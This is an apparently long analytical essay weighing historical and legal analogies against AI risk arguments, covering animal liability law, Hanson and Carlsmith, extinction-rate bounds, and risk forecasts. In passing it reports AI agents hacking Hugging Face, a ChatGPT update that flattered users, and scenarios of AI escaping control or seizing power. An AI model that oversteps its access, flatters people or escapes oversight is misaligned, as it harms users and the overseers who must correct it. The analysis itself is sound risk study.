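Death ends the rule of even the most secure tyrant. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and the country held free elections less than two years later. An AI model doesn't age, so nobody can wait for it to die. But it is easier to stop than a person in one respect, because its operator can switch it off in an afternoon without a trial. That advantage lasts only while the operator controls the machines and every copy of the model.

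Even a dictator depends on soldiers who obey. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet officials in Moscow collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Today's AI systems depend on people at least as much, for electricity, computer chips and repairs. Pessimists expect this to change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, assumes that misaligned AIs would become so much more powerful than humans that humans would have nothing to offer them in trade. Even without misalignment, AI could make a dictator less dependent on people, since obedient machines would reduce the need for soldiers.

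Of these conditions, the economist Robin Hanson emphasises punishment most. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he writes that economists think people keep the peace mainly because of threats of legal punishment and social disapproval. He is answering the claim that people keep the peace mostly because they care about one another, and that AIs would be more dangerous because they might not. For example, working adults could in principle band together, kill all the retired people and take their savings. This would be hard to organise, and they would also have to worry that the first such grab would make a second one easier, with themselves as the victims.

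If Hanson is right, an AI that lacks human sympathy could still behave well as long as it has something to fear, but it is unclear what that would be. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, treats an AI system as an object, like a dog, that can cause harm but bears no responsibility for it. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody could have fined the agents or sent them to prison. A court can order a company to pay, and the company can then retrain or delete its model. This deters the company's managers, but it deters the model only if the model anticipates the consequence and cares about it.

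### Powerful people and organisations

Some people and organisations escape one or more of these conditions, and society usually places extra controls on them. Americans limited their presidents to two elected terms in 1951, after Franklin Roosevelt had won four elections. Two officers in an American missile launch centre have to act together to launch, and the armed forces keep checking the health and conduct of people who handle nuclear weapons. The officers face these controls because of how much damage they could do, even if they are no more likely to cause harm than the average driver. The controls still have gaps, such as the president's power to order a launch without anyone else's consent.

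Corporations are a closer comparison with AI, because people create them deliberately and they don't die of old age. English statutes of 1279 and 1290 restricted gifts of land to the Church, partly because it never died and so never owed the payments due on a landholder's death. Modern corporations face audits, competition law and, in some industries, licensing. A person can lend a friend £100 without telling a regulator, but a bank needs a licence to take deposits from the public.

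Hanson describes large organisations as "superintelligent" because they do things that no individual could think through. Humanity has lived with them for centuries, and they also build and sell AI. He expects them to monitor their AI systems closely because they are liable for the damage and embarrassment the systems cause. This is a serious point in his favour, but organisations are still restrained by their reliance on people, who sleep, resign, talk to journalists and worry about prison. An organisation that replaced most of its staff with AI would lose many of those restraints while keeping its legal powers.

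States have the fewest restraints of all. No court can imprison a state, and other states can restrain it only through treaties, alliances, sanctions and the threat of war, which often fail. States are responsible for most of the wars and genocides that make the objection so forceful. Because these happened where restraints are weakest, they are poor evidence that society can safely leave dangerous minds alone, and they support special controls on anyone powerful enough to escape the usual ones.

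A critic can accept this and still object that the controls apply to people who already hold power. We don't apply the two-person rule to children who might grow up to be missile officers. Hanson expects AI's worst failures to resemble military coups, or managers stealing from a firm's owners, and thinks they would usually hurt the organisation responsible more than the rest of the world. Where outsiders might suffer more, he would extend liability law and perhaps require organisations to carry insurance. These are reasonable responses to harms that a court can assess afterwards, but they give much less protection against an AI that seizes power, because nobody would then be in a position to collect damages.

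### Wild animals, domestic animals and their keepers

Animals have some of the genetic layer but hardly any of the legal one, because statutes can't deter them. The law applies to the animal's keeper instead. Under the common law, the body of rules that judges developed in England and later in America, what the keeper owes depends on the kind of animal.

A person who is *strictly liable* for harm has to pay for it even if they took every reasonable precaution. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, the victim has to show that the person failed to take reasonable care. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* sets out the American rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. The owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for any physical harm it does. An animal is wild if it belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that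 is likely to injure someone unless restrained. For other animals, the owner is strictly liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that the animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and only if the harm results from those tendencies.

A tiger's owner is therefore liable if it injures someone, even if it has been gentle for ten years, whereas a spaniel's owner is liable without proof of carelessness only if the spaniel had already shown that it was unusually dangerous. Justia's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal*, a set of notes for Californian courts, quotes a ruling that a wild animal "is presumed to be vicious", so the owner's negligence is not at issue.

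In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* (1971) replaced the common-law rules with a similar division. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults normally have characteristics that make severe damage likely, or that make any damage they do likely to be severe. An elephant can qualify under this definition even if elephants seldom hurt anyone, because severity alone is enough. For an animal of any other species, the keeper is strictly liable if three conditions hold:

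1. The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe.
2. That likelihood was due to characteristics not normally found in the species, or found only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper knew of those characteristics. In some cases the knowledge of an employee or of a child in the household is enough.

American courts have had to decide how to treat domestic animals that are plainly dangerous. In 2012 a ram kept by Rodney MacHugh attacked his friend Jay Rhodes, an 82-year-old farmer in Washington State. MacHugh had picked the friendliest of three bottle-fed rams, and it had caused no trouble for a month. The ram knocked Rhodes down and kept butting him for up to half an hour, until a neighbour distracted it. Rhodes had a concussion, five broken ribs, and a broken sternum and shoulder. He refused to accuse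 his friend of carelessness and instead asked the court to make all ram owners strictly liable.

The court refused, and Siddoway (2015) gave the reasons in *Rhodes v. MacHugh*. Everyone knows that rams are more dangerous than ewes, but this is normal for rams, and farmers have long kept them for breeding. Their dangerous temper is inseparable from what makes them useful. The people most exposed to rams are mostly those who raise them and know their habits. A victim can still sue for negligence, and the owner of a dangerous kind of animal has to take more care than the owner of a placid one. Siddoway also observed that Washington's legislature had already made dog owners strictly liable for many bites.

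Some of this reasoning favours the critic, because it lets society tolerate a known danger if it is useful enough. But the reasons for tolerating rams don't transfer easily to frontier AI. Frontier models lack rams' long history of being kept by people, and an AI agent's mistakes may affect strangers who have never used one. The law can also add controls before any harm occurs. Britain has required a licence to keep many wild animals since 1976, and it has banned some types of dog.

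*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests a law for AI agents modelled on the *Animals Act 1971*. A user who knew of the danger and lost control of an agent would be liable for the resulting harm, whatever the user had intended. But misalignment may be random and sporadic, so the user may have had no reason to think the agent dangerous. Rhodes faced a similar obstacle, since the ram had given no warning. If legislators declared a whole category of agents dangerous, as the Act does with species, the individual agent's history wouldn't matter. However, they would need evidence about the category, and AI lacks such evidence.

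Both halves of the animal rule have a second difficulty. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) explains that strict liability presumes a person who creates a source of danger and can control it. A zookeeper can build a stronger cage, but someone who rents an agent from an AI company can only restrict what it has access to, not inspect or retrain it. It may therefore make more sense to hold the company liable.

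The *Restatement* also has a rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as some kinds of deliberate burning on farms. It covers an activity that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, but only if the activity is "not one of common usage". Asking a chatbot for a recipe is now too common to count. Training a frontier model might still count, because few companies do it, but a claimant would have to show that the risk is highly significant, which is disputed. Some lawyers share the critic's doubt about how tidily society draws such lines. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, asks whether these rules have a principled basis at all, and quotes the *Restatement*'s acknowledgement that they form a range of separate doctrines.

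### Hanson and the fear of a changed future

In the blog post *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, Hanson gives a more general explanation for why people treat AI differently. He argues that humans follow a rule of thumb of being warier of things the more they differ from the familiar. The rule is useful with strangers, because people are worse at predicting unfamiliar creatures. He thinks applying it to AI is a mistake, because AIs will be humanity's descendants, and evolution favours creatures that support their descendants, even very different ones.

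He calls AIs descendants because he counts culture as a form of inheritance. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, also in Quillette, he writes that developers are passing on humour, friendship, markets and law to AI systems, which will pass them on to the systems they help to build. He compares banning these descendants to banning people from leaving Earth. People who settled in space might one day outnumber and even threaten those who stayed behind, but they would be our descendants too, and he thinks it would be a mistake to prevent them from existing because of that possibility.

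One reader of *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* replied that humans also evolved instincts against predators, parasites and hostile tribes, and that advanced AIs may resemble these threats more than loving great-grandchildren. The argument is weak here because calling AIs descendants doesn't show how they will behave, and what natural selection favours is a poor guide to whether a particular machine is safe.

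Hanson's comparison with future humans is harder to dismiss. It starts from three assumptions:

1. Humans are culturally very flexible.
2. Cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at a pace that roughly follows technological and economic change.
3. Technological and economic change will speed up enormously in the next century or so, by a factor of more than 50.

If all three are true, human descendants will soon have values, beliefs and habits very different from those of people alive today. In AI safety terms, they will be misaligned with us. At fifty times the present pace, ten years would bring as much change as five centuries do now, so people might live to see descendants who are both alien to them and more powerful. On this view, the future would not have shared our values even without AI, and AI only makes this easier to see. Hanson grants that a single AI that suddenly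 improved itself and took over would be worse in one respect, because it would be less likely than a whole changing society to respect the property of the people it had overtaken.

The argument depends most on the third assumption. Without it, values still drift, but over many generations, and few people worry about what their descendants will believe in the year 3000. A critic who doubts that AI will transform the economy would have trouble accepting a fiftyfold acceleration, so not every sceptic can use this argument.

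### Carlsmith's two replies

Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, reconstructs Hanson's charge roughly as follows:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think that AIs are likelier to commit murder, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and likelier to have values that would leave the future nearly worthless.
2. Neither belief is true.
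3. Their extra fear of AIs is therefore arbitrary favouritism towards their own group.

This objection, like the certification one, is a charge of inconsistency, and Carlsmith says the dispute is over step 2. He also points out that tolerating difference doesn't require trusting everyone. For example, a neighbour who likes killing people is different, but parents may reasonably keep their children away from him.

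Hanson expects AIs to act much as people do, because developers will design them for jobs that people now hold and because laws and social pressure will restrain them. Carlsmith's first reply is that he thinks Hanson moves too quickly from an AI's fitting into the economy to its having anything like human values. An employee can do excellent work for years while caring only about the salary. Carlsmith also doubts that legal incentives would keep protecting people if AIs held most of the hard power, meaning the means to use force. A tenant pays the rent partly because a court can order an eviction. If tenants also commanded the bailiffs and the army, the landlord would have to rely on their willingness to pay.

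Hanson's partial answer is that AIs would also have reason to fear one another, because a world in which anyone can seize property is dangerous for them too. One reader of Carlsmith's essay adds that AIs may not unite, just as clever people have never united to overthrow everyone else. This might preserve law among the AIs, but it would protect humans only if the AIs had some reason to include them. Powerful people have often kept agreements with one another while robbing those who had no say.

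Carlsmith's second reply accepts, for the sake of argument, that human values will drift until the future looks worthless by today's standards. If people care whether the future is good, they then have reason to worry about their own descendants as well as AI. The certification objection has the same gap, because the lack of certification for people and animals could be a reason to worry about them too, rather than a reason to relax about AI.

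Hanson can respond that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad of the process that produced their own values. A society devoted to cruelty would be just as glad that nobody had prevented it. He would ask instead whether the Greeks, after full reflection, would be glad they had left us free. Perhaps Aristotle would agree that slavery is wrong if someone explained why. But Hanson denies that reason explains much of the change in values over time. On his account, the Greeks might be horrified even after reflection, in which case their example gives us little reason to do the same.

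Carlsmith doesn't think this completely settles the argument. He shares Hanson's discomfort about one generation controlling what later ones value, and thinks people who work on AI alignment should feel it too. But that discomfort is about how much control is legitimate, not whether an AI would break the law.

### Farmers and hunter-gatherers

Some opponents of a pause in AI development accept that human extinction would be something new, but deny that AI is the first technology to threaten the end of the world. About 12,000 years ago, a band of hunter-gatherers could have seen farming as a threat to everything that mattered to them. War, slavery and replacement by farming populations did destroy whole hunter-gatherer cultures, but the wider world continued, and most people now think it gained from agriculture. By this reasoning, equating the end of humanity with the end of everything repeats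 the hunter-gatherers' mistake on a larger scale.

*If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring* argues that agriculture and industrialisation, probably the two largest technological revolutions, harmed the great majority of those immediately affected. It says that people had worse health and shorter lives for around ten thousand years after the invention of farming. Both revolutions eventually brought real benefits, but only to later generations.

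Most hunter-gatherers did not choose farming. The first farmers presumably expected to eat what they grew, but many other groups kept hunting and gathering until farmers outnumbered them and then displaced or killed them. Defenders of the comparison between farming and AI reply that most people today aren't building AI either, so a few people are again making the choice. This is accurate but not reassuring, because a hunter-gatherer who foresaw what farming would do to his band had good reason to oppose it, however well it turned out for other people's descendants.

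The comparison therefore depends on the moral premise that a future without humans could still contain most of what matters, because digital minds would live in it. People who defend this premise don't welcome human extinction. They expect humans and AIs to live together peacefully, regard violence by AIs as a terrible tragedy, and think the risk of extinction is small but credible. Someone who thinks humanity's survival matters in itself, or who wants their own children to live, can accept every historical fact in the comparison and still reject its conclusion.

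Even people who accept the premise have reason to care which AIs survive. The premise requires successors with lives worth having, but a system able to displace humanity might have no experiences at all, or might want only something trivial, such as more paperclips. So people who accept it would still need evidence about the particular systems that developers are building.

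## Natural hazards and the value of a long record

Humanity has lived with volcanoes, asteroids and other natural hazards for at least 200,000 years. People can use this record to put an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from such hazards, because a species that faced a high risk would probably not have lasted that long. AI has no comparable record, so comparing its risk with theirs requires other kinds of evidence.

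### The survival bound

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned humanity's survival into a number. Suppose that all natural hazards together have the same probability p of wiping out humanity in any given year. The chance of surviving T years is then

(1 − p)ᵀ

This is the formula behind the 3/n testing rule, with years in place of trials. The chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million if p were 1 in 10,000, and about 82% if p were 1 in a million. Humanity's survival is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate and very weak evidence against the lower one.

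To decide which rates to rule out, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare each one with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, under which survival is almost certain. A rate has a *relative likelihood* of one in ten if it makes humanity's survival ten times less probable than the baseline does. For small p, (1 − p)ᵀ is very close to e^(−pT), so the limit is

p = ln 10 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 1 in 87,000 a year

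A much stricter test rules out only the rates that would have given humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. Replacing ln 10 with ln 1,000,000 gives an upper limit of about 1 in 14,000 a year, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are almost certain that the true rate is lower. Their other limits use the same formula with earlier starting points.

| Starting point | Years survived | Limit at one in ten | Limit at one in a million |
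|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| An older fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

None of these limits is set at 95% confidence, which would give about 1 in 67,000 for 200,000 years of survival. The limits for the whole genus need more caution than the others, because a genus can survive while most of its species die out. A disaster that killed every *Homo erectus* but spared one related species would leave the two-million-year record unbroken.

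The method covers asteroids, eruptions and anything else that could have killed our ancestors, including dangers that nobody has identified. This is an advantage over safety engineering, where engineers can only analyse the failures that somebody has thought of.

But the bound applies only to extinction, an extreme outcome. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across the wide range of environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Foragers who lived through a volcanic winter did not depend on power stations or grain shipments. Their survival is poor evidence that a modern city would cope with the same eruption, so the long record is much less reassuring about the collapse of civilisation than about extinction.

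### The survivorship objection

A long record of survival can mislead because only survivors can observe it. If natural hazards wiped out most intelligent species within a few thousand years, the few that survived by luck would still have an unbroken record and might wrongly conclude that their world was safe.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this objection by adding a second event to the model. At some point after a species appears, it becomes able to study its own past, for example by developing language, writing and science. They call this step *observerhood* and recalculate the likelihood of each extinction rate on the condition that observerhood came before extinction. They try four versions:

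1. Observerhood has the same chance of arriving in every year.
2. The chance rises over time, perhaps because populations grow.
3. Several steps have to happen in sequence.
4. Observerhood takes a fixed number of years, with no element of chance.

If observerhood has a constant yearly chance of arising, the correction is small even when that chance is extremely low. As the chance approaches zero, the likelihood of an extinction rate μ after t years approaches (1 + μt)e^(−μt), instead of the uncorrected e^(−μt). This raises the one-in-ten limit on the yearly extinction rate from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and the one-in-a-million limit from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

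The correction is small because a high extinction rate leaves little time for observers to evolve. Suppose species typically last 1,000 years, but observers typically take a million years to evolve. The few species that produce observers will have done so unusually fast, and will look back on a record of roughly 1,000 years. Observers with a 200,000-year record are therefore probably not living in such a world.

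This argument fails in the fixed-time version. If observerhood always takes 190,000 years, every observer will look back on at least 190,000 years of survival, however great the danger, so only the last 10,000 years are informative. The one-in-ten limit then weakens to about 1 in 4,300. The second and third versions approach this result if early observerhood is almost impossible.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such rigid timing is implausible. With an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year and a fixed wait of 200,000 years, humanity would have had less than a 1 in 200 million chance of surviving. Anyone who accepts that humanity was that lucky should also allow for a species that develops science unusually early. They add that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe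 and western Asia. This shows that culture doesn't develop on a fixed schedule, but it is weaker evidence about science, which no known human group developed anywhere near that early.

Better evidence comes from records that don't depend on human survival. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has at most about a 1 in 560,000 chance of going extinct each year. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. The geological record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. The extinction rates implied by these records are all below the limits for *Homo sapiens*, as expected if the limits are sound.

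### Eruptions, asteroids and modern complications

Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often the triggering event for an individual hazard happens. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, according to estimates collected by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, and flood basalts, which are vast outpourings of lava, happen about once in 32 million years.

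The rate of supervolcanic eruptions can exceed the limits on the extinction rate, as long as most of these eruptions leave people alive. One estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that this exceeds even their limit of 1 in 14,000, but it is slightly below that limit and well above the limit of 1 in 87,000. The largest eruption of the past 2 million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Most other great apes also show no sign of a population crash at the time.

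The argument assumes that natural risks have not risen, but modern conditions can raise them. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have killed people in only one valley, and a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The long record is still a useful check on claims about natural hazards combined with modern conditions. Anyone who says that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also believe that modern life has multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870.

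### What a short record allows

The same formula works for newer hazards. At 95% confidence, T years without an extinction give a limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/T)

The first nuclear explosions were in 1945, 81 years ago. AI agents capable enough to do useful work have existed for about three years.

| Hazard | Years without human extinction | Highest yearly risk the record allows |
|---|---|---|
| All natural hazards | 200,000 | 0.0015% |
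| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 3.6% |
| Capable AI agents | 3 | 63% |

These percentages are upper limits, and reading them as estimates would be a serious mistake. The only fact about AI used in the calculation is its three-year record, so a new umbrella design that went on sale three years ago would also get 63%. We dismiss the risk from the umbrella because we know how umbrellas work and can't think of any way for one to kill everyone, not because of its record.

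Counting uses instead of years does not change the yearly ceiling, even though people have used AI systems billions of times without a catastrophe. If n uses have passed safely in three years, the 3/n rule limits the risk per use to 3/n. Another year at the same pace adds n/3 uses, so the expected number of catastrophes is at most 3/n × n/3, which is 1. If uses are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is then at most 1 − e⁻¹, or 63% again. If people use AI more next year than they did on average in the past three, the ceiling is higher.

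The record for nuclear weapons is short, but near misses provide some of the evidence it lacks. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. They conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones. The conclusion is reasonable, but the calculation combines a politician's impression with a made-up fraction, and they acknowledge that they have to speculate far more here than for natural hazards.

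### When the hazard keeps changing

A short record is even less informative when the hazard changes quickly. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that their method still works if the risk varies, but it then puts an upper limit only on the average risk over the whole period. That average is a good guide to next year's risk from volcanoes, but it may not be for AI.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4 (March 2023) at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 214 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. METR has since lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't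 reliably measure longer horizons.

So most of AI's three-year record comes from systems much weaker than today's. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk rises in proportion to the time horizon, and that the horizon doubles every four months, close to a 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute. All the risk that people have lived through so far then adds up to what they would face at today's level in

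(1/3 of a year) ÷ ln 2 ≈ 0.48 years

Three years without a catastrophe would count as less than six months of experience with current systems. The upper limit on yearly risk would rise from 63% to over 99%, so the record would rule out almost no level of risk.

This argument is weakest in assuming that risk rises with the time horizon. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model that can finish a longer programming job isn't necessarily more dangerous, especially if its developer has also improved the safeguards. But a critic who cites the past three years as reassurance has to assume that today's systems are about as safe as those of 2023, which the record can't establish.

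### Hazards ranked side by side

The record can't be used to estimate the risk from AI, so researchers have asked people for their estimates. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of the three researchers behind the survival bound, reviewed the evidence on the main hazards and ranked them by his own judgement of the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He thought his numbers could easily be three times too high or too low.

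The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, used a tournament instead. In 2022 it recruited 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting political and economic events. Participants made individual forecasts, debated them in teams and then revised them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

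| Hazard | Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | Median expert, extinction by 2100 | Median superforecaster, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and similar | 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |

Ord's column covers more than extinction, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. Still, AI ranks at or near the top in all three columns, and natural hazards rank at the bottom. The experts and superforecasters agree almost exactly about asteroids and supervolcanoes, which have a long record, but their estimates for AI differ by a factor of eight. Their estimates for engineered pathogens differ by a factor of a hundred, so AI isn't the only hazard on which informed people disagree widely.

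Months of argument did little to narrow the gap. The institute later checked the forecasts whose deadlines had passed. In 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress, and in 2026 the institute thought its median expert was still underestimating it. This gives some reason to distrust the lowest numbers in the AI row. But accuracy on near-term questions wasn't correlated with estimates of extinction risk, so the check doesn't show who is right about extinction.

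*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which RAND produced after a 2022 US law required an assessment of such risks, covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND declined to rank them. For each hazard, the report examines how it could lead to disaster, what the consequences would be, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. Where possible, it also gives a frequency. An asteroid about three kilometres across, large enough to devastate the whole planet, hits roughly once in 10 million years, and a supereruption occurs roughly once in 15,000. For nuclear war, the report cites published estimates of the probability this century that range from negligible to more than 80%. For AI, it calls the likelihood "deeply uncertain" and gives no number.

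Willis and colleagues have two reasons for not comparing the six hazards mainly by probability. The evidence on several hazards is so thin that the researchers would have little confidence in an estimate from any source. The hazards also work so differently that a single scale would "submerge more information than it would reveal". For example, a government has to weigh AI's benefits against its danger, but an asteroid has no benefits to weigh. Besides deaths, the researchers consider damaged ecosystems, unstable societies and reduced human capabilities, which a table of extinction probabilities leaves out.

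Their entries on what people could do list ways to recover from nuclear war and pandemics, such as stockpiling food or developing medicines faster. The entry for AI is "not applicable", because nobody knows what the disaster would look like.

Other researchers have ranked AI despite the same difficulty. PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* summarises a study of solar flares, supervolcanoes, pandemics and AI, which concludes that AI most likely poses the highest risk of the four and is the hardest to predict. The difficulty of predicting AI's risk makes it harder to rank AI first with confidence. A RAND scientist writing in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* instead describes pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than extinction by AI.

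### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use these numbers at all. They object that the probabilities are personal judgements, with no past cases or accepted theory behind them, and regard them as feelings expressed with false precision. Russell's comparison with nuclear power faces the same objection about missing evidence and theory.

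A good forecasting record doesn't help much in judging estimates of rare disasters, because forecasters earn it on events that happen fairly often. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it doesn't happen. A common scoring method squares the error, so the first forecaster loses 0.0001 points and the second almost nothing. Nobody would notice that difference over a few hundred ordinary questions, even though the first forecaster thinks the disaster is a hundred times more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to study the subject. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

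They are right that little can be concluded from these numbers, since Ord's figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters' median. Willis and colleagues reached much the same view of the evidence while working for a government department that takes the risk seriously, so a person can accept this view without being a sceptic about AI.

The policy advice is less convincing. The probability is unknown, and a government that chooses only measures that make sense if the risk is negligible is acting as if it knew the risk was low. It could just as well ask which measures would be adequate if the risk were high. People who fear AI may be more likely to study its risks, but bias can also run the other way, since people who think AI is safe may be more likely to build it. Forecasters in both groups have underestimated its progress.

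How much the unreliability of these estimates matters depends on the decision. Suppose a modest measure, such as requiring developers to report serious incidents, is justified if the chance of extinction this century is above 0.01%. Every estimate for AI in the table is well above that, so the disagreement among them hardly matters. If a drastic measure, such as a long halt to development, is justified only above 5%, then only Ord's estimate of the three is high enough. Anyone who argues for a halt because of Ord's 10% is relying on the kind of precision that Narayanan and Kapoor say doesn't exist.

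### "But AI is different"

A more general complaint is that people who worry about AI won't let any historical comparison count against them. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three examples:

1. People have controlled other people by force for thousands of years, so they could control AI. The reply is that a superintelligence would be more capable than any human captive and would have stranger goals.
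2. Humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly pursue one goal, so there is little reason to expect it of AI. The reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so that we can't foresee.
3. AI systems aren't yet improving themselves in a runaway process, because computing power limits them. The reply is that a smarter system would get round the limit.

Each time, one person offers a *base rate* (how often an event has occurred in comparable cases) or some other lesson from experience, and another imagines a future system powerful enough to make the comparison fail. AgentMa calls the premise "self-sealing" because the sceptic's evidence never applies to the imagined system, and nothing that present systems do can refute the believer's scenario. AgentMa thinks this explains why well-informed people who share the same facts put the risk anywhere from 1% to 50%.

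AgentMa adds that philosophical predictions of this kind have a poor record. Historians still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet added to national income, even though both have extensive records. If people can't explain past events, they should expect to do worse at predicting an unprecedented technology.

This is a strong objection to one style of argument. People can answer any doubt with "a superintelligence would find a way", so that answer shouldn't make anyone more confident. Those who use it should also be able to say what they would expect to see if they were wrong. But some of the disputed claims can be tested against evidence. AgentMa wrote in May 2026 that current systems showed no runaway self-improvement, and further research can confirm or overturn that. The time horizons that METR measures could also have stopped growing, which would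 have counted against the pessimists.

The comparison with history is also limited. Historians find it hard to divide the credit for abolition among several causes, but predicting that something could happen is often easier than explaining exactly why it did. A fire officer can warn that a dry forest is likely to burn this summer without being able to tell afterwards which spark started the fire.

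Vivek S, who replied to the post, accepts that past technologies are a good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy. He doesn't think they can show whether AI will eventually do all human mental work. Electricity and television didn't, but he argues that nobody could have described how they would, while there is a fairly clear way for AI to do it. He sees no good alternative to reasoning about concepts for questions such as how likely humans are to lose control of their future, though he warns that it is easy to be deeply confused in either direction.

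His reply is persuasive when no suitable class of past cases exists, and choosing a class for AI is difficult. The base rate is comforting if AI belongs with earlier inventions, none of which has caused human extinction. It is alarming if AI belongs with the arrival of a more capable species, since Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our own ancestors probably drove some other human species to extinction. Both classes differ from AI in an important way, because earlier inventions didn't plan and the Neanderthals didn't design *Homo sapiens*. Anyone who picks one has already made a judgement about how AI works, and it is better to state that judgement openly than to leave it implicit in a base rate.

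Reasoning about mechanisms can be useful without producing a probability. Willis and colleagues recommend tracing each hazard through the steps that would lead to disaster, partly to find out which steps people understand and where they could intervene. Someone who fears that an AI agent will escape its developer's control can say what access it would need, how it would pay for computing power and who might notice. Researchers can test some of those steps separately. Such an account is weaker evidence than an asteroid's orbit because no established theory connects the steps, but unlike an appeal to unlimited intelligence, researchers can correct it.

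Another comment on *But AI is Different* came from Luci, which describes itself as an autonomous AI agent and admits to a stake in the question. Luci argues that AgentMa's doubts apply equally to both sides. If nobody can predict an unprecedented system, confidence that AI resembles earlier technologies is no better founded than confidence that it doesn't. Luci concludes that people should be very uncertain, and that uncertainty is a reason for caution when so much is at stake.

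The first half of this is right, so AgentMa's argument does not show that the risk is low. The second half needs more support. Uncertainty and high stakes would justify caution about any imaginable disaster, however implausible. To justify special caution about AI, people have to identify properties of the technology that make a disaster credible and show that real systems have them.

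## Scale through copying, speed and shared faults

Scale is the easiest of the three properties to observe, because AI companies depend on it to make money. A driving instructor who has trained one good driver has to start again with the next pupil, but a developer needs to train a model only once. Copying then works like this:

1. The developer stores the trained model's parameters as files.
2. Computers copy these files exactly, as they would a photograph.
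3. The developer loads the copies onto thousands of machines, each of which can serve many users at once.
4. Any fault in the parameters is therefore in every copy, and can reach all the users on the same day.

In October 2025 OpenAI said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and Google reported more than 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. Each company runs several versions of its model, so these people don't all use the same one, but a single model can still advise far more people than a human can, and its faults can mislead far more people too. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users and praised their bad ideas. OpenAI's standard tests had not caught the problem, and the company withdrew the update within days.

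### A million drivers or a million copies

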